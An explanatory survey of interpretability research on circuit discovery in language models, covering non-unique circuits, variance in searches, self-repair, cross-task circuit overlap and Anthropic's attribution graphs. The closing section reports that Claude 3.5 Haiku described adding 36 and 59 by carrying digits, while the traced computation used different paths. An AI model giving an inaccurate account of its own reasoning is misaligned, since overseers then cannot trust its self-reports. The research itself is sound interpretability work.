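Even with a better ablation method, several different circuits could each reproduce the network's behavior. To find out how common this is, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

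Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. A single neuron can be read in several ways. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts anything above 0.2 as "on", and AND if the threshold is 0.7. They counted only readings in which every gate was consistent with the gates feeding it, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 across all the circuits.

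Searching in the opposite direction, from algorithm to neurons, didn't help. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons whose states matched each algorithm's steps. To count as a match, changing a step and changing the corresponding neurons always had to have the same effect on the output. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, with a combined total of 159 placements, so a perfect match under intervention did not identify which algorithm the network used.

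As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations, counted as circuit readings, rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals overstate the number of different mechanisms, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection. The networks are also far simpler than a language model, which uses the same parts for many tasks and so may have less room for alternative circuits. But language models are also far larger, and in these experiments larger networks had more alternatives. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. They also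 doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve it, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject a quite different explanation.

### Variation between samples and settings

Researchers can repeat a circuit search and check whether it returns the same circuit, even though nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for EAP-IG, the gradient-based search method described earlier. They tested GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 on three tasks: indirect objects, subject–verb agreement, and naming a year later than a given one. For each combination of model and task, they drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, so that some examples appeared several times and others not at all, and searched for a circuit in each dataset.

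To compare two circuits with edge sets E₁ and E₂, they used the Jaccard index:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. For circuits found from resampled data, it averaged 0.561 across all models and tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The overlap was higher for circuits found from newly generated examples (0.790) and from paraphrased prompts (0.799), although the paraphrases did not cover subject–verb agreement. The circuits from resampled data also gave a different answer from the full model on an average of 44% of inputs.

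Some of this variation comes from the network rather than the method. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. Plain EAP added more noise, and the standard deviation of its estimates often exceeded the mean. An edge that matters a lot on some inputs and little on others may pass the threshold in one sample and miss it in the next. Someone estimating a use rate wants to measure that difference between inputs.

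The search settings had an even larger effect. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings of EAP-IG returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges. These circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of inputs, but they shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. The index fell as low as 0.071 on the indirect-object task, but this is weaker evidence because all the circuits for that task disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, and there is little reason to expect two failed searches to find the same edges.

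Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that instability does not prove that a network contains several equally good circuits, since more data or better estimates might reduce it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence that they can. It introduces a method, CEAP, and compares it with EAP-IG on four samples of 1,000 examples per task. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and usually more, with similar faithfulness. The paper also reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so it runs a separate search for each template. A search over mixed templates may be unstable because it averages several mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues found for mixed tasks.

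### Components that compensate for an ablation

All these methods assume that altering one part of the network leaves the rest working as before. The backup heads in GPT-2 small break this assumption because they take over when the name movers are removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same behaviour in whole layers. When researchers ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it might be expected to produce spare capacity.

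Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such compensation on ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They began with a head's direct effect, which is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing compensates, ablating the head should lower the logit by that amount. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

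For example, suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit, and ablation reduces that effect to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, though sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. It also varied so much from token to token that a head's average self-repair was a poor guide to any single prediction.

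Some self-repair happens without a spare component taking over the removed head's work. Part of it comes from LayerNorm, which divides the activations by a measure of their overall size before the transformer computes its final scores. Removing a head often reduces that size, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head contributes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

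Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name mover heads move names in other kinds of text, but normally don't in the indirect-object task, where they contribute little. When the researchers gave these heads the input that the name movers usually receive, they began to move names in that task too. The backup heads are therefore a small example of a working ability that the model seldom uses.

A single ablation would not distinguish a backup head from the A-or-B case, because the output survives the removal in both. In the normal run, A and B are both active, while a backup head begins to contribute only after the main head is removed. Researchers who want to know what a model used therefore need to record contributions in the normal run as well as the effects of removal.

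Rushing and Nanda think that circuit searches mostly still work despite self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that has been removed. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when the repair is partial. A search is more likely to miss a component if the task is narrow, because repair can then be complete, or if the component's measured importance is close to the cut-off.

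### Tests against statistical standards and known circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposed three strict statistical tests for deciding whether a circuit is good enough to accept. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each score higher than the other about half the time (within ten percentage points). The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of the rest of the model is statistically independent of the full model's. The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges by removing each edge of the circuit in turn. It compares the effect with that of adding a random path, which should be irrelevant, to the circuit and removing one of that path's edges.

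The tests covered six published circuits. Two came from networks built with Tracr, a program that compiles a written algorithm into a transformer's weights, so their true circuits were known. The other four came from trained models. They included the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a computer program's documentation.

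| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, and about 50% from the circuit for later years, with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

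Some of the failures reflect how strict the tests are. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores below the model but ignores the size of the gap, so a circuit that always scored slightly lower would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not reveal a difference or a dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

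If the circuit contains both A and B, the minimality test classes each as unnecessary because removing either one alone has no effect, even though removing both would stop the output. In Wang and colleagues' version, other components can be removed first. Removing A after B does stop the output, and vice versa, so both count as necessary. This may partly explain why all 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit passed their test while its edges failed the later test. The two studies also differed in what they ablated, since the first removed heads and the second removed edges.

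Researchers can use compiled networks to check a search method against the right answer, but only if they agree on what that answer is. One of the Tracr networks computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Patching that edge from another input changes nothing because the new values are identical, while setting it to zero destroys the information and breaks the network. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the true circuit and tested three search methods that relied on patching, none of which fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by the edges that matter under patching, and adapted all three methods to work on edges, each recovered the circuits perfectly.

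That result shows the methods work under favourable conditions. A tiny compiled network lacks the backup and overlapping mechanisms found in trained models, and the results were less clear-cut on the trained network that Mueller and colleagues used.

### Replies to the problem of non-uniqueness

One reply is to report a family of circuits. For the A-or-B network, a family containing both minimal circuits would be an accurate answer. Eventually a search might return a probability for each possible circuit. In their study of variance, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating every search on at least 100 resampled datasets and publishing the average overlap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the Jaccard index is above 0.8, a level that the average in their own experiments did not reach. But resampling reveals only the alternatives that the search returns. If a search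 method always broke ties in favour of A, the overlap would be 1 and B would never appear.

A second proposal is to vary the intervention, for example by changing the type and strength of the corruption, and keep only the components that appear every time. This guards against a circuit that exists only under one setting, but it can discard real contributors. If a component must show an effect both when researchers remove it and when they restore it, A and B both fail. Also, not every disagreement between interventions is an error, because zero ablation and mean ablation require the circuit to do different tasks.

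Researchers can also drop the cut-off and give each component a graded importance score. One such score, the Shapley value from game theory, averages the effect of removing a component over every order in which the components could be removed. In the A-or-B network, removing A changes the output only if B has already been removed, which is true in half the orders, so A and B each get ½. This avoids an arbitrary choice between them. But when the output needs both components, removing A changes it only if B is still there, which is also true in half the orders, so each again gets ½. The score therefore can't distinguish a spare component from an indispensable one, and researchers would also have to report the effect of removing each component on its own.

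Researchers may also stop a test early because the score looks good, or steer it towards suspected failures, and none of these replies addresses either practice. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) argues that a single reported number may then reflect these choices rather than a stable causal effect, and proposes an evaluation designed to remain valid despite them.

Others reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view in their work on small networks, noting that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They also describe a dispute over patching. Makelov and colleagues warned that a patch may activate a normally dormant pathway and so produce the expected output by a route the model does not normally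 take. Wu and colleagues answered that the resulting explanation was still useful for prediction and control. Such an explanation may be enough for a developer who wants to change the model's behaviour, although Joshi and colleagues object that control achieved on one set of prompts often fails on another. It does not help with attribution, which requires identifying the route the model took without the patch.

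### Attribution claims that survive

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. That count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal, which the original researchers may not have intended. Claims that go beyond their evidence usually do so in a few familiar ways, such as describing "a circuit" as "the circuit", or calling a circuit necessary when the evidence shows only that it is sufficient.

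Weaker versions of these claims hold even when the circuit is not unique. Finding a second circuit does not disprove that the first is enough to produce a behaviour on certain inputs under a certain ablation, or that removing a particular set of components changes the behaviour. A researcher can also say that the network used component A, component B or both. If a third component, C, has to pass on the signal from whichever of them fires, C's role is not in doubt, because every circuit for the output includes it.

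Finding a faithful circuit for capability A is not enough to show that the network used A rather than capability B. The network may have used a component even if removing it had no effect, and it may have a capability even if one search did not find the circuit for it.

This affects the use rate of the earlier model that can add in full but drops the carries on harder sums. On easy sums, its two procedures give the same answers. If both are active, they are related like A and B, and faithfulness on those sums cannot show which one the model used. If the model gets a harder sum wrong, the full procedure did not determine the output, although it may have run and been outweighed. To tell the procedures apart, a researcher has to include sums on which they give different answers and measure what each contributes in the unaltered run.

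## Comparing the circuits of different tasks

To test whether a model uses the same parts for two tasks, researchers find the circuit for each task and compare them. If the model uses the same addition capability to solve "23 + 34" and a word problem about marbles, the two circuits should share many edges. Keeping only one task's circuit intact should also preserve much of the model's behaviour on the other task.

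### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

Intersection over union (IoU), another name for the Jaccard index, measures overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Cross-task faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour on one task, T, remains when only the circuit for another task, S, is left intact:

F(S→T) = average of (m_S − m′) / (m − m′)

This is normalised faithfulness, averaged over the input pairs for T. m and m′ are the full model's metric on the clean and corrupted inputs, and m_S is the metric when everything outside S's circuit is corrupted. Only the list of edges comes from S.

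IoU and F(S→T) can disagree. Suppose each circuit has ten edges and they share eight, so the IoU is 8/12 = 0.67. If one of the two edges that are in T's circuit but not in S's is the only one that brings in the numbers for T, S's circuit works from corrupted numbers and F(S→T) is 0. Now suppose the circuits share only two edges, so the IoU is 2/18 = 0.11, but those two carry nearly all of the effect. If m is 4, m′ is −4 and m_S is 3.2, F(S→T) is 7.2/8 = 0.9.

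IoU is the same in both directions, but cross-task faithfulness often isn't, because a large circuit may contain everything needed for a small circuit's task. A difference in size also limits IoU. If one circuit has 0.7% of the model's edges and another has 3%, their IoU cannot exceed 0.23, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. A low IoU may still be well above chance, since two random circuits with 2.5% of the edges each would have an IoU of about 0.013.

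### Calculating an expression and spelling it out

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) applied both measures to ten tasks in five open models: three sizes of Qwen3, plus Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It used 500 pairs of clean and corrupted inputs per task and found the circuits with EAP-IG. The main analysis kept the top 2.5% of edges.

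Three of the tasks require calculation, with the problem in digits, in number words or as a short story. Two more require converting an expression from digits to words or back, without calculating it. Another involves identifying which part of an expression to calculate first, and its linguistic counterpart involves identifying the head word of the lowest constituent in a short sentence. The last three test subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns, and categories (e.g. a rose is a flower).

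The main comparison is between calculating 2 * 12 + 3, which gives 27, and spelling it out as "two times twelve plus three". Both tasks use the same expression, so any difference between their circuits should come mainly from what the model has to do with it. The IoU between circuits was low for most pairs of tasks. It was relatively high between calculating in digits and calculating in words, and between the two conversion tasks, but not between calculating and spelling out. The table gives some of the faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B.

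| Circuit found on | Score on calculating, digits | Score on calculating, words | Score on spelling out | Score on subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating, digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculating, words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuits for calculating in digits and in words are almost interchangeable, which supports the view of Kisako and colleagues that vocabulary alone does not determine the circuit. The circuits for calculating and spelling out are only partly distinct. The calculation circuit scores 0.40 on spelling out, compared with 0.98 for the spelling circuit. The spelling circuit scores 0.48 on calculation, which is 80% of the calculation circuit's 0.60. Both cross-task scores are well above those of the subject–verb circuit, so the two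 tasks probably share some parts of their circuits, perhaps those that read the numbers.

Kisako and colleagues suggest that spelling out needs few edges, so a circuit fixed at 2.5% of the edges includes extra edges that happen to help with calculation. When they instead took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuit transferred less well. This fits their explanation, but a smaller circuit would tend to reproduce less of any other task anyway.

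They also scored only the first token of each answer. For "two times twelve plus three" that token is "two", so the spelling task mostly tests whether the model can name the first number. They rescored four tasks on complete answers in Qwen3-8B and found broadly similar patterns, although the circuit for calculating in words did worse on the spelling task. They did not search for new circuits using the complete answers.

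In Qwen3-8B, the calculation circuit scored only 0.36 on choosing which part of an expression to calculate first, even though this seems to be a necessary step in calculating it. The subject–verb circuit scored 0.31 on the same task. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models don't work through an expression step by step as people do, and may combine several terms at once or rely on memorised patterns. The circuits for the two parsing tasks, one on expressions and one on sentences, scored 0.18 and 0.14 on each other's task.

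Small denominators can make circuits look more similar than they are. If the full model's metric barely changes between the clean and corrupted inputs, m − m′ is close to zero and a tiny effect produces a large score. The study's charts also divide each score by the faithfulness of T's own circuit on T. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for choosing the first calculation scored only 0.24 on its own task, and the circuit for naming categories scored 0.26 on that same task. Dividing 0.26 by 0.24 gives 1.08, which looks like perfect transfer although both scores are low. Kisako and colleagues therefore advise reading the undivided scores and the raw metric as well.

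A circuit can be faithful to a model that often fails at the task. Llama-3.1-8B got only 11.4% of the word problems right, but its circuit for them had a faithfulness of 0.92.

### Formal and functional language tasks

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, who introduced EAP-IG, had already made a similar comparison over a wider range of tasks in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). They used a distinction from neuroscience between formal and functional competence. Formal competence means getting the form of language right, as in grammar and word formation. Functional competence means using language to do something else, such as reasoning or recalling facts. In people, largely separate brain regions seem to handle the two.

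The study covered five tasks of each kind in five models with two to eight billion parameters. For each task, the researchers took the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85.

| Pairs of tasks | Median IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05 (the two directions) |

The circuits for two formal tasks had hardly higher IoU than those for a formal and a functional task, so the models had no single region for language. The circuits for recalling a country's capital and recalling the country from its capital had an IoU of 0.43, but few other pairs came close. Cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could reproduce them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The division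 was even sharper when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of edges.

Both studies found low overlap between almost all circuits and a clearer pattern in cross-task faithfulness. Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic circuits are largely separate, while Hanna and colleagues find a separation on only one of their two measures. The linguistic circuits in the later study don't form a tight group either. In Qwen3-8B, the pronoun circuit scored 0.53 on naming categories, but the category circuit scored 0.08 on pronouns. Unlike the earlier study, the later one controls for wording by posing the same calculation in digits and in words.

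Hanna and colleagues favour cross-task faithfulness as a measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the edges that matter most, whereas IoU counts all edges equally. However, cross-task faithfulness, like ordinary faithfulness, can rise when a circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer. The subject–verb circuit in Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.60 even on its own task.

### Reused heads and double counting

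Evidence that different tasks share parts of their circuits goes back to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023). Critics had complained that each circuit explained only one artificial task. The study found the indirect-object circuit again in the larger GPT-2 medium and compared it with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. In that task, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil.

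Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most in either circuit, 25 (78%) appeared in both. In each task, some heads detect that a word is repeated and others copy a word from earlier in the text into the output. The circuits differ in the heads between these two groups. With names, the S-inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. With colours, another set of heads passes on which object the question is about. The 78% is not comparable with the IoUs above, because it counts heads instead of edges, and two circuits may connect the same head differently. Hanna and colleagues found an average IoU of 0.27 between the edge circuits for indirect objects, coloured objects and tracking what is in which box.

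An evaluator who treats names and colours as separate benchmarks would partly double count the copying heads. Good copying heads would raise a model's scores on both, and the scores would look like independent evidence of two abilities. GPT-2 medium preferred the right name every time but gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time, so the colour score still added information. To correct for the overlap, an evaluator would need to know how much each score depends on the shared heads, which can't be determined from the percentage of heads shared.

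Merullo and colleagues also looked at why the model failed on colours. It always named one of the three colours in the question, so it was copying properly but often from the wrong place. The S-inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers forced three of these heads and a negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes. This shows that the copying heads work when they receive a good signal, but not that the model could have picked the right colour unaided, because the researchers had told it which colours were wrong.

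### Ruling out general-purpose components

Copying is useful in so many tasks that sharing it is weak evidence that two tasks use the same capability. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit in their study included every MLP block in the model, but they could not say what this shared backbone does. When they excluded it, the circuits shrank to half their size or less. Some overlap remained, as the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

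Two circuits can also look alike because their tasks share an answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that attention heads selected on a symbolic task also affected a version of the task in ordinary language. Both versions had yes-or-no answers, and the paper acknowledges that the shared heads may have handled the answer instead of the evidence. A better comparison would use different answer formats for the two tasks and add a third task that shares a format with one of them but doesn't need the capability. If the shared heads matter just as much in the third task, they are probably general-purpose. The contrast between calculating and spelling out controls for the input in the same way.

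Comparing the shared parts with a random set of the same size is a weaker control. It tests whether the shared parts matter more than most others, but a general-purpose copying head would also pass.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) identified which neurons in the later MLP blocks of three Llama-3 models are used for arithmetic written in symbols, in Python code and as word problems. They then kept only the neurons common to all three formats and replaced the activations of the other neurons in those blocks with averages. For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the performance, far more than keeping random sets did. Performance fell rapidly when the shared neurons were removed, but removing random ones had little effect. The attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact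 throughout, so the result covers only the last part of the computation.

They also checked whether the shared neurons did the same job in each format. Earlier research had found that neurons like these respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder. In Llama-3-8B, the sets of patterns assigned to a neuron in two formats had an average Jaccard index of 0.75, but only 31% of neurons had exactly the same set in all three formats.

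In their final test, Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected over 97% of the failures. They infer that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit rather than the use of a different one. But the copied activations came from layer 16 onwards, and the answer can already be read from Llama-3-8B's activations by layer 19, so the copy may have included the finished answer. The researchers would need to restore only the inputs to the calculation, and let the later neurons compute the result, to show that the failing run could have done the calculation itself.

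### Separate components with the same function

Low overlap is also ambiguous, because a model could have two copies of the same addition procedure, one for digits and one for words, built from different heads. The IoU would be zero, and cross-task faithfulness might be too, even though the copies compute the same function. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a small-scale example of separate components doing the same job. Low faithfulness is also weak evidence of a different capability because Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for one variant of a task often fails on other variants.

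To detect a duplicate, researchers have to compare what the parts of the circuits compute. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which studies models that accept both text and images, divides each circuit into parts that handle the data, the question and the answer. It then compares the circuits for the two kinds of input by both function and components. A direct test is to swap intermediate results. Suppose two circuits both solve 2 * 12 + 3 by first working out 24. A researcher could run the second circuit on a problem where the intermediate result is 30 and the answer is 33, then replace its activation for 30 with the first circuit's activation for 24. If the answer changes to 27, the two circuits handle that step the same way. A failed swap would be only weak evidence that they compute different things, because both might compute 24 but represent it differently.

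Whether the two copies count as one capability depends on the definition. They compute the same function, but fine-tuning could damage one and leave the other intact.

### Predicting success from a shared circuit

If a shared circuit reflects a shared capability, its use should help to predict which questions the model gets right. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey et al., 2026) tested this on 13 models. Their median accuracy was 87.4% on sums written in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish words and 6.8% in Italian words. For each model and format, the researchers used gradients to find the 1% of MLP neurons that most influenced the model's own answer, right or wrong. Measuring influence on the correct answer instead could have picked out neurons the model hadn't used.

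The average IoU with the circuit for digits was only 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, but accuracy followed the same order. Models with more overlap also tended to do better in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), while the result for Italian was not statistically significant. Low overlap can therefore still be informative when researchers compare it across formats and models.

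De Varda and colleagues then added up the influence of the digit circuit's neurons for each question written in words. The model was almost always wrong when the total was low and more often right when it was high, though it still failed on many of the high-total questions. Patching the activations directly, instead of estimating their effect, gave a similar result. The digit circuit also predicted success much better than random neurons from the same layers.

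This comes close to distinguishing whether the model used a capability from whether it succeeded. When an answer is wrong, little influence from the digit circuit suggests that the capability went unused, and a lot of influence suggests that the model used it but still failed. But the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted correctness at least as well, and the researchers say they cannot infer what the neurons compute. Model A's full addition procedure and its shortcut without carries might use many of the same neurons, so high total influence on a harder sum would not show which one produced the answer.

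## Tracing the computation behind a single output

De Varda and colleagues could measure how much a circuit influenced the answer to one question, but they could not tell what its neurons had computed. An attribution graph is a diagram meant to supply that detail by showing which features influenced other features and the output on one input. A feature is a direction in a network's activation space that responds to something a person can often name, such as the state of Texas or a number ending in 6.

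The best-known version of the method comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

### Replacing the MLP blocks

Single neurons are awkward units for such a diagram because many respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the output of each MLP block from the activations that enter it. The transcoder's units are the features. There are a very large number of them, but a penalty during training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any one token.

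In an ordinary transcoder, each feature helps to imitate one block. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

Here x_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, and the matrix W_ℓ converts it into feature activations a_ℓ. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The matrix D_{k→ℓ} converts the features of layer k into a contribution to layer ℓ. The sum of these contributions, ŷ_ℓ, is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP block's true output, y_ℓ. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and y_ℓ, plus the penalty on active features.

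Transcoders are far from perfect imitations of a model's MLP blocks. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and its normalised error is 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also trained a transcoder with 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model. They tested it on tokens that the small model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When the transcoder replaced the MLP blocks, the model's top prediction stayed the same only half the time.

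The features also depend on the training run. Transcoders start training with random weights, so two transcoders for the same model may divide its computation differently. If a graph lacks a feature for some concept, the model may not have used the concept, or the transcoder may not have learned a feature for it.

### Working back from one token

To explain a particular output, the researchers first correct the imitation so that it matches the model exactly on that prompt. They add error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also fix two things at their values from the original run: the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws from each position, and the divisors in LayerNorm. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the input to another is a simple product:

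edge from s to t = a_s · w_{s→t}

The activation of feature s is a_s, and w_{s→t} is the amount that one unit of s adds to the input of t, so the edge from s to t has the value a_s w_{s→t}. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. In a hypothetical example, a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 3 from features for Texas, 2 from features for capital cities and 1 from an error node. Its total input is 6, half of it from the Texas features. The error node's contribution can't be interpreted, and it can't be traced further back because error nodes have no incoming edges.

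The calculation runs backwards from the output token to the prompt tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, either directly or through other nodes. The pruned graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that no influence came from error nodes or pruned nodes. A version with 55 nodes scored 0.70.

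People then label the features by reading passages of text that activate each one, and group features with similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no automatic method that could handle every case. The diagrams in both papers therefore depend on the researchers' judgement about which features belong together and which are worth showing.

The corrected imitation matches the model's output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. To test whether they do, the researchers intervene on the original model. They suppress a group of features, often by setting each one to the negative of its normal value, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the influence of one on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating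 the first. The imitation and the model responded similarly to a change one layer after it was made, but their responses diverged more with each further layer. Claims about long chains of features therefore need more support than claims about neighbouring features.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model could have produced this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a link between Dallas and Austin memorised from similar sentences in its training text.

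The graph contained two routes to "Austin". In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". In the other, the Dallas features promoted "Austin" directly. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

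In a further test, they traced the same question about Oakland and replaced the Texas features in the Dallas run with the California features from the Oakland run. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the shortcut should still have favoured "Austin", but it was too weak to override the swapped features.

This is good evidence that the model can use an intermediate step about the state to choose its answer. It is weaker evidence of how much that step contributed in the normal run, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the replacement features. Some swaps needed stronger activation, particularly when the replacement was not a US state. The model also used two-step reasoning and a memorised association at the same time, so how much it used either is again a matter of degree.

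Counting the steps in a graph can also mislead, because a short path may reflect the transcoder rather than the model. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", an ordinary transcoder gave a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, while a cross-layer transcoder merged them all into features in the first layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it also hides how features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other.

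### Adding 36 and 59

In the addition example, the way the model computed 36 + 59 differed from the way it said it did. To label the features, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. They found several parallel paths. Some features tracked rough size, responding to numbers near 36 and near 60 and leading to a feature for sums near 92. Others tracked only the last digits. One of these responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is the correct answer, 95.

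The last-digit features work like entries in a memorised table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs them. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" received its input directly from the two numbers, with the first number a adding p(a) and the second number b adding q(b), and was active when the total was positive. It should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) must both be positive. These two totals have the same sum as p(1) + q(3) and p(2) + q(4), so at least one of the latter must also be positive, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network needs an intermediate layer of more specific features to avoid such mistakes.

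Interventions mostly confirmed that the paths were separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened but the path for rough size did not. The model then gave 98 with high confidence, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

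Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They found no such procedure in the graph for that conversation. The graph contained the same features for rough size and last digits as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process. One example doesn't establish how often such reports are wrong, but it shows that a fluent description of a method is not evidence that the model used it.

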